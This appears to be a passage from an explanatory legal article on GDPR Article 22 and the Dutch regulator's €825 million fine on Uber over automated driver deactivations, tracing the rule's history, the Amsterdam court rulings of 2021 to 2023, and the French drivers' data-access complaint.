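# The Dutch data protection authority's €825 million fine on Uber over automated decisions about drivers

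## The European rule on decisions made by software alone

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and announced four days later. It found that between 2018 and 2022 software had blocked drivers' accounts without human assessment, and that Uber had not properly told the drivers about this. Uber is contesting the fine. Only Meta's €1.2 billion penalty has been larger under the EU's data protection law, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

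That law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since 25 May 2018. It governs how organisations handle information about identifiable people. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and the data subject is the person the data describe. Most of the GDPR covers collecting, storing and sharing data, while Article 22 covers a controller's use of data to make decisions about a person without human involvement. The case summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists Article 22 and Article 13, which covers the duty to inform, as the legal basis.

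### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

The rule is some forty years older than the GDPR. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces it to a French political scandal. A news report revealed that the government planned to link all its records on each citizen through a single identifier, in a database called SAFARI. The debate that followed led to the data protection law of 1978. The government's draft covered only courts and public administrations, but Parliament extended it to private decisions, so that no company could assess a person's behaviour solely on the basis of an automated profile. Judges could not base such an assessment even partly on one.

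The legislators were mostly worried about the future. They had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States, they feared that decisions would lose their "humane character", and they expected officials to use the machine to avoid responsibility. They also conceded that human decisions can be wrong.

Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea to every member state. The European Commission, defending its draft in 1992, warned that a computer's output has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. The concern therefore also covered people who nominally decide but in fact defer to the computer, and most of the argument about human review is now about such cases. Article 15 had two exceptions, for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. It had little practical effect, and Gellert,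 van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) observe in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that courts and regulators had hardly applied it.

When the EU replaced the 1995 directive, the European Parliament wanted the new rule to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. The Council of national governments kept "solely", and its version became law. Article 22 therefore does not cover a decision made almost entirely by software if a person made a small but real contribution. Article 22 also drops the 1995 rule's condition that the processing be meant to evaluate a person's characteristics, such as reliability or performance at work, although Djeffal reports that some commentators still read that condition into it. It adds explicit consent as a further exception.

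### What counts as a decision, and when it is "solely" automated

Article 22(1) gives the data subject a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right explicitly covers profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone, but it also applies to automated decisions that don't involve profiling.

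The GDPR does not define "decision". Davis and Schwemer argue in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* that the word should cover recommendations and other steps that lead to a particular outcome for a person. The EU's highest court moved in that direction in 2023, in a case on credit scores. The British regulator, the ICO, covers the United Kingdom's version of the article in *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR*, and advises looking for the step that "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the effect on the person. For example, a ride-hailing company might compute a driver's fraud score, compare it with a threshold, close the account and send a message. Closing the account is plainly a decision, and the score may be one too if the later steps simply follow from it.

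Even simple software can make automated decisions. The main regulatory text on the subject, the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), gives the example of a speeding fine issued purely on a camera's evidence, which is an automated decision with or without profiling. By the same reasoning, a fixed rule that closes every account whose average rating drops below a certain number is automated decision-making.

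The Working Party was the advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities and the forerunner of the European Data Protection Board. It revised the guidelines, often cited as WP251, in February 2018, three months before the GDPR began to apply. On "solely" it started from the plain meaning, that no human takes part in the decision, and then closed the obvious loophole. A controller cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies what the software produces and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. For human involvement to count, the controller must make sure that:

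- the oversight is meaningful and more than "a token gesture";
- the reviewer has the authority and the competence to change the decision;
- the reviewer considers all the relevant data.

The test depends on what reviewers do in practice. A job description that empowers someone to overrule the software satisfies the requirement of authority, but it doesn't show what the reviewer saw on the screen, how long they had, or whether they ever disagreed. The Article 29 Working Party set no minimum rate of disagreement, and it is hard to see how it could have, because a reviewer who confirms 99 flags in 100 may be rubber-stamping them or may be working with accurate software. It did tell controllers to record the degree and stage of human involvement in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, which an investigator can then compare with what the staff actually did.

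The AP's consultation paper, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), also defines "solely" as without meaningful human intervention, citing the guidelines. The boundary is still unclear. Gellert and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. Article 22 arguably does not apply, but in 2021 they wanted courts to define the boundary more clearly.

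### Legal and similarly significant effects

Article 22 applies only to decisions that have a legal effect on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A legal effect changes someone's rights or status. The Article 29 Working Party lists the cancellation of a contract, the denial of a social benefit guaranteed by law, and refusal of entry to a country as examples. A "similarly" significant effect must be nearly as serious. The decision must have the potential to significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, to have a prolonged or permanent impact, or at the extreme to exclude or discriminate against them. Refusing someone credit or an employment opportunity can qualify, but showing an advertisement for a fashion shop to women of a certain age in Brussels typically does not.

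A permanent deactivation from the app clearly meets this standard. The case for a temporary one is less obvious, because its effects may not last long. But a decision has to meet only one of the criteria, and a driver who cannot work loses income from the first hour. The French data protection authority relied on that loss in its statement on the Uber fine, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), noting that a driver with a blocked account can neither take rides nor generate revenue. Scholars also disagree about whether favourable decisions can count as significant, but that dispute does not affect drivers who are blocked from the app, since a block is unfavourable.

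### Three exceptions, and the safeguards attached to them

A controller may take solely automated decisions with serious effects in three situations.

**The decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract** with the data subject. The Article 29 Working Party accepts that human involvement can be impractical because of the quantity of data, and gives the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post, who may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. But the automated decision is not necessary if another effective and less intrusive method would achieve the same goal, and being faster or cheaper is not enough to make it necessary.

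**EU or national law authorises the decision** and lays down suitable safeguards. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion, and the security and reliability of a service, as examples of what such a law might cover. A company that fights fraud cannot rely on the recital alone, because the exception requires a law that authorises the decision.

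**The data subject has given explicit consent.** The GDPR does not define "explicit", and the Working Party warns that consent is not always an appropriate basis. Controllers must show that people understood exactly what they were agreeing to.

This list does not include "legitimate interests", a common justification for processing data elsewhere in the GDPR. Preventing fraud is a recognised example of such an interest. The Working Party states in a footnote that a legitimate interest cannot make profiling lawful once the profiling falls within Article 22(1). A company may therefore have a good reason to look for fraud, but that reason does not entitle it to let software alone punish fraud.

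Where a controller relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The reviewer needs the power to change the outcome and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the person supplies. As good practice, the Working Party suggests providing a link to an appeals process when the decision arrives, with a timetable and a named contact. A controller may base these decisions on sensitive data, such as health data, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest under a law.

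### A prohibition, or a right that someone must invoke

The wording of Article 22(1) left room for dispute over whether it prohibits certain fully automated decisions or gives people a right they must exercise. Suppose a company closes a thousand accounts automatically, no exception applies, and ten of the account holders demand that a human decide. If the article is a prohibition, the company has broken the law a thousand times, even if nobody complains. If it is a right that people must exercise, the company doesn't break the law until it refuses one of the ten.

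Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, set out the arguments for reading the article as a prohibition and as a right, and favour the right. They point out that the text uses the word "right" in its English, French, German, Italian and Spanish versions, and that the article sits in a chapter headed "Rights of the data subject". They also argue that the EU would have little reason to make companies inform people of automated decisions "referred to in Article 22(1)" if it prohibited those decisions. The European Banking Federation had earlier taken the same side in *Automated individual decision-making and profiling* (2017), which asked regulators to drop the idea of a full prohibition.

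The best argument for reading Article 22(1) as a prohibition is the exception for consent, which Thouvenin and colleagues call powerful. If people had to object before Article 22(1) protected them, anyone content with an automated decision could stay silent, and nobody would need an exception for those who agree. The Article 29 Working Party added that Recital 71 lists the cases in which such decisions "should be allowed", which implies that otherwise they are not. The duty to inform still serves a purpose under a prohibition, because controllers must tell people about the automated decisions that the exceptions permit. Thouvenin and colleagues reply that the duty should then have referred to Article 22(2), where the exceptions are. That is a fair complaint about drafting but little more, because a decision that an exception permits is still a decision of the kind Article 22(1) describes.

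Djeffal notes that if enforcement depends on individuals taking action, controllers may be tempted to break the rule and hope that few people act. The risk is greater when people do not know that software made the decision.

Under the 1995 directive, national laws in Germany, Austria, Belgium and Finland prohibited decisions made by software alone, while the United Kingdom gave people a right to object. An Austrian court and two Dutch courts later read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition without explaining why. The question reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a credit-scoring case usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. In its press release, the CJEU described such decisions as "prohibited in principle by the GDPR". *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, concludes from this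 that the individual does not have to invoke the rule.

This point is fundamental for Uber because the AP could find a violation without showing that any driver had demanded a human decision and been refused. The judgment came in December 2023, after the period the fine covers, but the regulators' guidelines had set out the same reading before the GDPR took effect. Although a company could call the law unsettled in those years, it could hardly say it had no warning.

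### What a company must tell people

A person who does not know that software made a decision is unlikely to contest it. Articles 13 to 15 address this by requiring controllers to tell people about such decisions. Article 13 requires a controller that collects data directly from a person to provide this information at the time of collection. Article 14 covers data obtained from elsewhere, and Article 15 lets the person ask for the information later.

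The required content for decisions under Article 22 is the same each time. The controller must disclose that it makes such decisions, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the decisions' significance and likely consequences for the person.

According to the Article 29 Working Party, a controller giving "meaningful" information should explain the criteria behind a decision simply, and in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons for it. The controller does not have to disclose the source code. A lender, for instance, would name the main characteristics it considered, such as payment arrears or insolvency records, and say where the information came from and why it was relevant. For a driver, this would presumably mean explaining which kinds of behaviour raise a suspicion of fraud, how customer ratings affect the decision, and that the driver may lose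 their account.

Companies often object that their systems are too complex to explain, an argument the Working Party rejects outright. They also cite secrecy. The GDPR's preamble gives trade secrets some protection, but not as an excuse for refusing information. Fraud detection makes the problem harder, because an explanation detailed enough to help an honest driver may also help a dishonest one. Djeffal discusses a parallel in German tax law, which keeps the tax authorities' risk-management systems secret for this reason, and suggests that independent oversight may sometimes protect people better than disclosure.

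The law is less clear about how far people are entitled to an explanation of their own case. Recital 71 mentions "an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals are not legally binding. The Working Party reads Article 15 as a right to general information about the factors behind a decision and their overall weight, which should still be useful to anyone who wants to challenge it.

These specific duties apply only to decisions that fall under Article 22, so the word "solely" determines both whether the article covers a decision and whether the company owes these duties. A company that says its staff make the decisions will therefore also say it has no logic to disclose, although the GDPR's general requirements of fairness and transparency still apply.

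### One blocked account, three designs

An invented case shows which decisions the rule covers. Karim drives for a ride-hailing company. On a Friday evening, the company's software finds that the routes of four of his trips do not match the fares, which it treats as a sign of fraud.

Karim's app stops working at 19:02 because the software has blocked his account, and no employee looks at the case. This is a solely automated decision, even though engineers chose the pattern and set the threshold months earlier. The ICO notes that human involvement somewhere in a system's life does not by itself amount to meaningful review.

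*The software flags the account and a person decides.* Karim keeps driving while an employee reviews his file. She can see the trip records, notices that a closed bridge explains two of the detours, and is free to dismiss the flag. Whatever she decides, the decision is not solely automated. But if she sees only a score, has a few seconds for each case and routinely confirms every flag, the decision is solely automated under the Working Party's test, because she is only passing on the software's result.

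*The software blocks the account and a person hears an appeal.* Karim's app stops at 19:02, he objects, and an employee restores his access on Monday. This is also a solely automated decision, because it took effect before anyone assessed it. Karim lost a weekend's earnings, which the appeal does not give back. To distinguish automated from human loan decisions, the Article 29 Working Party asks whether there was a "prior and meaningful assessment by a human".

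Article 22(3) requires a company that already has an exception to offer this sort of appeal, but the appeal cannot replace the exception. Karim's company would have to show that blocking him first was necessary for its contract with him. The design in which an employee decides weakens that argument, because it looks like a less intrusive way to achieve the same end. The company might answer that fraud happens too fast or that there are too many flags for its staff to read, but it would need evidence for either claim. The case is harder if the block lasts ten minutes while an employee looks at the file, because the guidelines give no minimum duration for a significant effect and reasonable lawyers could disagree.

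### Who enforces the rule

Each member state has its own data protection authority, which can investigate and impose fines. The maximum fine for the most serious class of violations is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. People can also go to court themselves, as Uber drivers did in Amsterdam.

A company that operates across the EU could in principle face more than two dozen authorities over the same conduct. The GDPR avoids this with its one-stop-shop procedure. The authority of the country where the company has its main EU establishment leads the case and agrees the decision with the other authorities concerned. People can still complain to the authority in their own country.

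The Uber case followed this route. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The CNIL forwarded the complaint to the AP, which took the lead because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The AP opened its investigation in April 2021, according to *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*, the law firm Taylor Wessing's account of an earlier fine from the same complaint. The CNIL worked with the AP on the checks and the analysis of the evidence, and later examined the draft decision. The AP addressed the fine to Uber B.V. in Amsterdam and its American parent, Uber Technologies Inc. The CNIL informed the French complainants of the outcome.

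## How Uber removed drivers, and what the Amsterdam courts found, 2018 to 2023

The French drivers complained to a regulator, and regulators do most of their fact-finding in private. The best public evidence on how Uber removed drivers comes from lawsuits that another group of drivers, most of them British, brought in Amsterdam from 2020 onwards. They said Uber had wrongly accused them of fraud and had let software decide to remove them. Uber had to describe its procedure to the judges to defend itself. A district court accepted the description in 2021, but in 2023 an appeal court held that Uber had not backed it up for three of the four drivers in the main case.

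### From a fraud flag to a permanent deactivation

Drivers photograph themselves to prove their identity, and Uber authenticates them using facial recognition and location data, according to ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021). Uber would not tell the broadcaster how many drivers had lost their accounts by failing the photo checks, or how often the technology made mistakes. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*, Abdifatah Abdalla, a driver in London, said Uber accused him of sharing his account after the app detected two sign-in attempts from different locations, but gave him no evidence.

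Uber has good reason to look for account sharing, since a passenger could end up in a car with an unlicensed driver. But two sign-ins don't prove that a driver shared his account, because an honest driver whose phone reports the wrong location might also produce them.

Uber detected fraud using software called ERAF, which applied dozens of rules covering several types of fraud, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the appeal by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati. When a driver's data matched a rule, the software flagged possible fraud. The drivers later sued to learn which factors went into these flags and how much each one counted.

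A flag could lead to a warning and a temporary deactivation. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, one of a series of case summaries from a foundation that tracks labour law, reports that the appeal court referred to that sequence when it considered what Uber's staff did afterwards. The AP later found that the temporary deactivation was fully automated in fraud cases.

According to Uber, staff on its Operational Risk team for Europe, the Middle East and Africa then reviewed the flagged cases in Kraków, Poland. Internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances besides the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud. The law firm De Clercq and WageIndicator's *March 2021* both report that two members of the team had to agree before Uber permanently deactivated an account. However, two people who read the same flag and follow the same protocol can easily make the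 same mistake.

Uber then sent the driver a message. In the main case, it told each of the four drivers that it had permanently deactivated their account for fraud and would not reconsider. Only the message to the third driver described the alleged behaviour.

Uber told the courts that its staff made the decision to deactivate users found to have committed fraud. According to BDK Advokati, however, Uber's privacy notice from the period gave this as an example of an automated decision. Companies draft such notices broadly, so the wording doesn't show how Uber handled any particular driver.

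Drivers who lost their Uber accounts could also lose work elsewhere. A month after Uber permanently deactivated Abdalla's account, Transport for London, which licenses the city's private-hire drivers, revoked his licence. He could then no longer drive for the rival apps Kapten and Bolt.

### Low customer ratings

Uber could also end a driver's access because of customer ratings, without suspecting fraud. Passengers rate a driver from one to five stars after a trip, and Uber calculates an average. In its Dutch-language Community Guidelines, Uber tells users that their feedback helps the company take appropriate measures.

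One rating changes a new driver's average much more than an experienced driver's. If a driver has ten ratings that average 4.7, a single one-star rating lowers the average to about 4.36. For a driver with a hundred ratings and the same average, it lowers it only to about 4.66. If the minimum were 4.5 (an invented figure), the one-star rating would get the first driver removed but not the second.

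According to the European Data Protection Board's summary of the AP's decision, Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers whose reviews were too low and permanently deactivated those whose reviews stayed low. Neither the Board nor the CNIL says in its public account what the threshold was, how many trips went into the average, or what warnings drivers received. A timely warning would matter a good deal in practice because it would give a driver a chance to improve, but it matters less under Article 22 because it is not a human review.

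The Amsterdam claimants had lost their accounts over alleged fraud, so the courts did not rule on a removal for low ratings. Ratings came up in these cases mainly as data the drivers wanted to see. According to the drivers' union, the ADCU, the district court ordered Uber in March 2021 to reveal the ratings for individual trips without identifying the passengers. A driver who sees only an average can't tell which trips lowered it or whether the scores were fair.

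A separate employment ruling in September 2021 considered how ratings affect drivers who keep their accounts. The Amsterdam District Court (2021) held that the relationship between Uber and its drivers had all the characteristics of an employment contract, and referred to "modern employer authority". According to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, one of the court's reasons was that the rating system had a disciplining effect. Uber appealed.

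### The district court accepts Uber's account

Two British organisations, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, backed the lawsuits. Worker Info Exchange is a non-profit that helps workers obtain data about themselves. James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, who won a landmark workers' rights case against Uber at the UK Supreme Court in February 2021, led the action, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021). The claimants went to Amsterdam because Uber and its competitor Ola controlled their drivers' data from the Netherlands.

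The litigation began in July 2020, when four British drivers sued Uber for access to their data and the company's algorithms (DutchNews.nl, *UK taxi drivers take Uber to court for access to personal details*, 2020). The ADCU also backed a claim over permanent deactivations for fraud. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Uber responded by telling the BBC that it closed accounts only after a manual review.

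On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in three cases, two against Uber and one against Ola. In the deactivation case, four drivers argued that software had removed them and asked for the logic behind the decision. The court accepted Uber's account of the Kraków team and the rule that two reviewers must agree, and found that people had made the decisions. Article 22 therefore did not apply, and the drivers had no right to learn how the software worked.

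The court did not test Uber's description of its risk team. As Gellert and colleagues explain, Dutch civil procedure treats a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested this one. They might have struggled to do so, because a driver in London who had received a short message about fraud had no way of knowing what two employees in Poland had done with his file. Gellert and colleagues nevertheless called the case "clear-cut", because a whole team took the decisions. The case was clear-cut only if the team really assessed those decisions, which nobody had yet examined.

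According to Vice, the court ordered Uber to share data it had used against two of the drivers, but it awarded no damages and told the drivers to make more specific requests.

In the second Uber case, about access to data more generally, the drivers wanted to know how the app matched them with passengers. Ratings played some part in the matching, but the court found their influence too small to affect drivers significantly. It also held that the drivers had not properly explained why the matching had a legal or similarly significant effect, so Uber did not have to disclose the logic behind it.

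The drivers had more success against Ola. Its software cut drivers' pay when it classified a trip as invalid, and the court ruled that these deductions fell under Article 22 because they affected the drivers' rights under their contract. Ola had to give the drivers the main assessment criteria and explain their role, so that they could check whether the decisions were correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues knew of no earlier European judgment that recognised such a right to an explanation. The drivers failed to show that Ola's earnings profiles, detection of irregularities or allocation of trips affected them significantly. According to Eurofound, Ola still had to give them access to the information behind its earnings profiles and fraud scores.

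Both organisations considered appealing. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, they objected that the court had required drivers to prove they were subject to automated decisions before they could demand transparency. The objection has some force, since the company holds most of the evidence about an automated decision.

### Six drivers win by default

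A month later the same court appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. In a judgment published on 14 April 2021, it ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers, including Abdalla, because Uber had dismissed them through decisions based solely on automated processing. The order in case C/13/696010 gave Uber one week to restore the accounts and required it to pay €3,536.89 in costs, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021).

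This is because Uber had not defended the case, and the ruling was a default judgment, as ITPro's *Uber ordered to reinstate drivers fired by its algorithm* reports. A Dutch court normally grants an undefended claim unless it looks unlawful or unfounded, so the court never weighed the drivers' version against Uber's. Uber insisted at the time that a human looked at the automated flag before it deactivated any account.

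The trade journal International Employment Lawyer reported that Uber moved to contest the judgment. The union and the drivers' lawyers do not mention the outcome in their accounts of the later rulings, and the 2023 appeals arose from the March judgments. It would therefore be unsafe to cite the April reinstatement order as a lasting win for the drivers. The order is also no better as evidence than the March ruling in Uber's favour, because in both cases the court accepted the winning side's account after the other side had not contested it.

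### The appeal court looks for evidence of a review

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the three March cases on 4 April 2023. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* gives the number of drivers in each.

| Case number | Subject | Drivers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793 | Permanent deactivation by Uber | 4 | Three drivers win, one loses |
| ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796 | Access to data held by Uber | 6 | Uber must explain pricing and the allocation of trips |
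| ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:804 | Access to data held by Ola | 3 | Ola must explain its earnings profiles and fraud scores |

In the deactivation case, the court readily found that the drivers had been affected considerably, because they could no longer work through the app, and legally, because Uber had ended their contracts. It also found that Uber had profiled them to assess their performance, reliability and behaviour, which Uber had not seriously disputed. The remaining question was whether a person had played a meaningful part in the decisions.

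Uber gave the same account as in 2021. ERAF produced a signal, and two members of the risk team investigated it under internal protocols and made the decision. This time the court wanted to know what the reviewers had actually done. It concluded that Uber had not shown their work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", for several reasons:

- Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions about these drivers.
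- It did not make clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.
- The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.
- Uber offered no examples or figures for cases in which its staff spoke to a driver after a temporary deactivation and only then decided whether to make it permanent.

The court therefore treated the permanent deactivations of the first, second and fourth drivers as solely automated decisions, and found that Uber had infringed Article 22. The court had no proof that the reviewers in Kraków approved every flag without scrutiny, and they may have read the files carefully. But Uber had access to the protocols, the case records and the employees, and produced too little evidence to persuade the judges. Records of how long each review took, or of how many flags the team had dismissed, might have helped its case.

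The third driver lost because Uber had interviewed him or her before the permanent deactivation, which neither side disputed. The court found that the interview made it plausible enough that a person had really looked into the case. It had no comparable evidence for the other three drivers. Article 22 doesn't require an interview before a human decision, and an interviewer can have made up their mind beforehand.

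This approach shifted some of the burden of proof onto Uber. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a Leiden law professor's site, include the question of whether the judgment partly reversed the burden. Under the ordinary Dutch rule, a party that relies on a fact must prove it, but the GDPR makes controllers responsible for showing that they comply. The drivers couldn't have observed the review, so it seems fair to expect Uber to show that it took place.

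Published summaries of this appeal contradict each other. WageIndicator reports that Uber failed to show that human intervention was more than a symbolic act, but then gives the ruling as "All cases involved meaningful human intervention", which matches the district court's 2021 finding. Fountain Court Chambers, a London barristers' chambers where a member advised the drivers' lawyer, says the appeal court overturned that finding. BDK Advokati, which had no apparent stake in the case, reports the same result driver by driver.

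WageIndicator also appears to have swapped two of the case numbers, listing the deactivation case as 796 and the data-access case as 793. The most reliable published guide to the numbering is legal scholar Ljubiša Metikoš's 2023 commentary in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"). It cites the judgments by paragraph and places the refusal of one driver's request in 793, at paragraph 3.25. This fits the deactivation case, which the third driver lost.

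### Trade secrets and the right to an explanation

Because Article 22 applied to three of the drivers, Uber owed them an explanation. It refused, saying that details of its anti-fraud processes were trade secrets, and that dishonest drivers could use them to avoid detection and competitors could exploit them.

The court rejected this defence. The GDPR's exception limits the right to receive a copy of one's data, but does not remove the duty to disclose that automated decision-making exists. Dutch law lets a company refuse information to protect the rights of others, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Uber had refused everything and had not argued that a complete refusal met this standard. It could have given a partial explanation and withheld its most sensitive details.

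The explanation had to cover the factors that Uber took into account and their respective weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons for the decision. Under this fairly modest requirement, Uber could tell a driver, for instance, that conflicting sign-ins counted heavily against him without revealing how many it would tolerate, a number that would be much more useful to a fraudster than to an honest driver.

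The court also held, in the companies' favour, that the right to this kind of explanation covers only the solely automated decisions described in Article 22. Metikoš criticises this narrow reading, arguing that the GDPR's wording, including "at least in those cases", can also cover decisions in which software plays a large part but a person makes the final decision. The Austrian data protection authority had read the wording that way in 2020. Metikoš concedes that the text is unclear enough to make the Dutch court's view understandable.

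The narrow reading counted against the third driver. The court accepted that a person had really been involved in that case, so it did not find that Uber had wrongly refused the driver's request.

### Pricing, matching and the Ola appeal

In the two data-access appeals, the court extended Article 22 to decisions much smaller than the loss of an account. The district court had found in 2021 that matching drivers with passengers did not significantly affect Uber's drivers, but the appeal court looked at the cumulative effect. Uber's dynamic pricing applied to every passenger a driver carried, and the court described the results as "successive decisions, each with financial consequences", which together determined the driver's income. It ordered Uber to disclose how it used drivers' data and profiles to set prices, and how automated decisions allocated trips among waiting drivers.

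A court that adds up the effects of many small pricing decisions might also add up the effects of repeated, very short deactivations, although the Amsterdam judges did not have to decide that.

Anton Ekker, the drivers' lawyer, said the court had also classed the rating of drivers as automated decision-making under Article 22. Uber had a month from receiving formal notice of the order to hand over the personal data the drivers had requested. According to the summary of the data-access case in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber could not provide the data as PDF files, because the GDPR entitles people to some of their data in a machine-readable form.

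In the Ola appeal, the drivers wanted to know about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and how Ola allocated trips, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. In 2021 they had won an explanation of only the deductions from their pay. The appeal court ordered Ola to provide meaningful information about how it used the profiles and scores in automated decisions on work and fares. It rejected Ola's trade secrets argument, as it had Uber's.

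Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", which it said included meaningful human review. It pointed out that the previous court had accepted this, and that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers whom it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020 in very specific circumstances. Four drivers are a very small sample, but Uber described the two-person review as its general procedure, so its failure to substantiate it raises doubts about other cases as well.

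### Uber withholds the explanation

Six months later two of the drivers, one from the United Kingdom and one from Portugal, were back in court because Uber had still not told them how its software reached its conclusions. On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal judgment. By then Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, growing by €4,000 a day with no upper limit, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

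The €584,000 was a periodic penalty, which Dutch courts can attach to an order to make disobeying it expensive. The money goes to the party who won the order, in this case the two drivers. At €4,000 a day, the sum represents 146 days of non-compliance. Some reports, including Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023), incorrectly called it a fine.

Uber had sent the drivers some information, but only about the human review that followed the flag, which the appeal court had already dismissed as largely symbolic. It had not disclosed the profiling, the factors or the logic. It argued again that it needed to protect its security and trade secrets, and that the decisions had not been automated. Judge R.A. Dudok van Heel would not reopen the question of whether they were automated. She considered the failure to disclose serious, and wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying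 to withhold certain information" to avoid giving insight into its business and revenue model. She also refused to suspend or cap the penalty. These details come from the union that supported the claim, although it quotes the judgment directly.

### How far the judgments support the later fine

The AP's fine and the Amsterdam judgments concern the same company and overlapping periods, but their findings overlap less than that suggests. For suspected fraud, the AP found that temporary deactivations were fully automated. The appeal court ruled on permanent deactivations for fraud, which came later in the process and which Uber said its risk team had reviewed. A careful review in Kraków could have changed the outcome in court, but not whether the earlier temporary deactivation was automated.

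The AP found that Uber had automated both temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. The Amsterdam judgments are of almost no use in assessing that finding because none of the drivers in those cases had lost an account over low ratings. After the fine, Uber said that its fraud suspensions had usually been brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2026). The Amsterdam courts did not examine the first claim, which concerns how serious the suspensions were. Uber made a claim similar to the second in the appeal court, which did not find it proven for three drivers.

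The civil judges in Amsterdam relied on what the parties told them, and Uber lost largely because it did not explain enough. An authority that imposes a fine normally has to prove the violation, but it can demand documents and question staff, which the drivers could not do. The French drivers whose complaint the AP was handling had not taken part in the Amsterdam cases. The AP's findings therefore need their own evidence, and a court could uphold or reject them without contradicting the 2023 judgments.

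The lawsuits make it less likely that the objection surprised Uber. By April 2021, well before the end of the period the fine covers, drivers had argued in two separate court cases that software had dismissed them.

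## The French drivers' complaint and the first fines, 2019 to 2024

While the British drivers were suing Uber in Amsterdam, a group of French drivers took their case to the data protection authorities. Brahim Ben Ali led the group, with support from PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people obtain the data apps and platforms hold on them. Their complaint led the AP to fine Uber €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024, before it ruled on deactivation. According to the Dutch technology publication Computable, the AP had also fined Uber €600,000 in 2018 in an unrelated case, for reporting a data breach too late.

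### What the drivers asked for and what they got

The GDPR's right of access lets anyone ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds on them. LDH's *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024) lists the data that Uber had made very hard to obtain: log-in and log-out times, locations, routes, and comments by customers and Uber about a driver's work. Drivers needed these records for the French employment tribunals, where many were arguing that they were really employees. Log-in and log-out times, for example, could help show how many hours a driver had worked. PersonalData.IO's guide for Uber Eats couriers, *Pourquoi récupérer vos données ?* (2025), suggests more everyday uses, such as checking that Uber has calculated their pay correctly.

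The AP's decision on the second fine, *Besluit tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete* (2024), sets out how Uber says it answers such requests. Most drivers use an automatic tool called "Download Your Data", which compiles a standard set of records. If the tool cannot answer a request, an employee in Europe logs into Uber's American servers and enters the driver's account number and search terms. A few hours later the system produces a spreadsheet. The employee removes anything outside the request, repeats the search if something is missing, and has the system send the driver a download link. In early 2023 Uber handled about 25 requests a month this way.

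The drivers received CSV files, which store tables as lines of plain text with commas between the values. France also uses the comma as its decimal mark, so a spreadsheet program there may not recognise it as a separator. A driver who opened the file could find each trip's date, distance and fare run together in a single line. Uber supplied 26 pages of notes to explain the columns, all in English, on subjects such as telematics and device data.

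Even a readable file gave a driver incomplete information. *Rapport de transparence de Uber* (2024), PersonalData.IO's working paper on Uber in Geneva, found that passengers received more types of data than drivers, and suggested combining the two sets to learn more about drivers' work.

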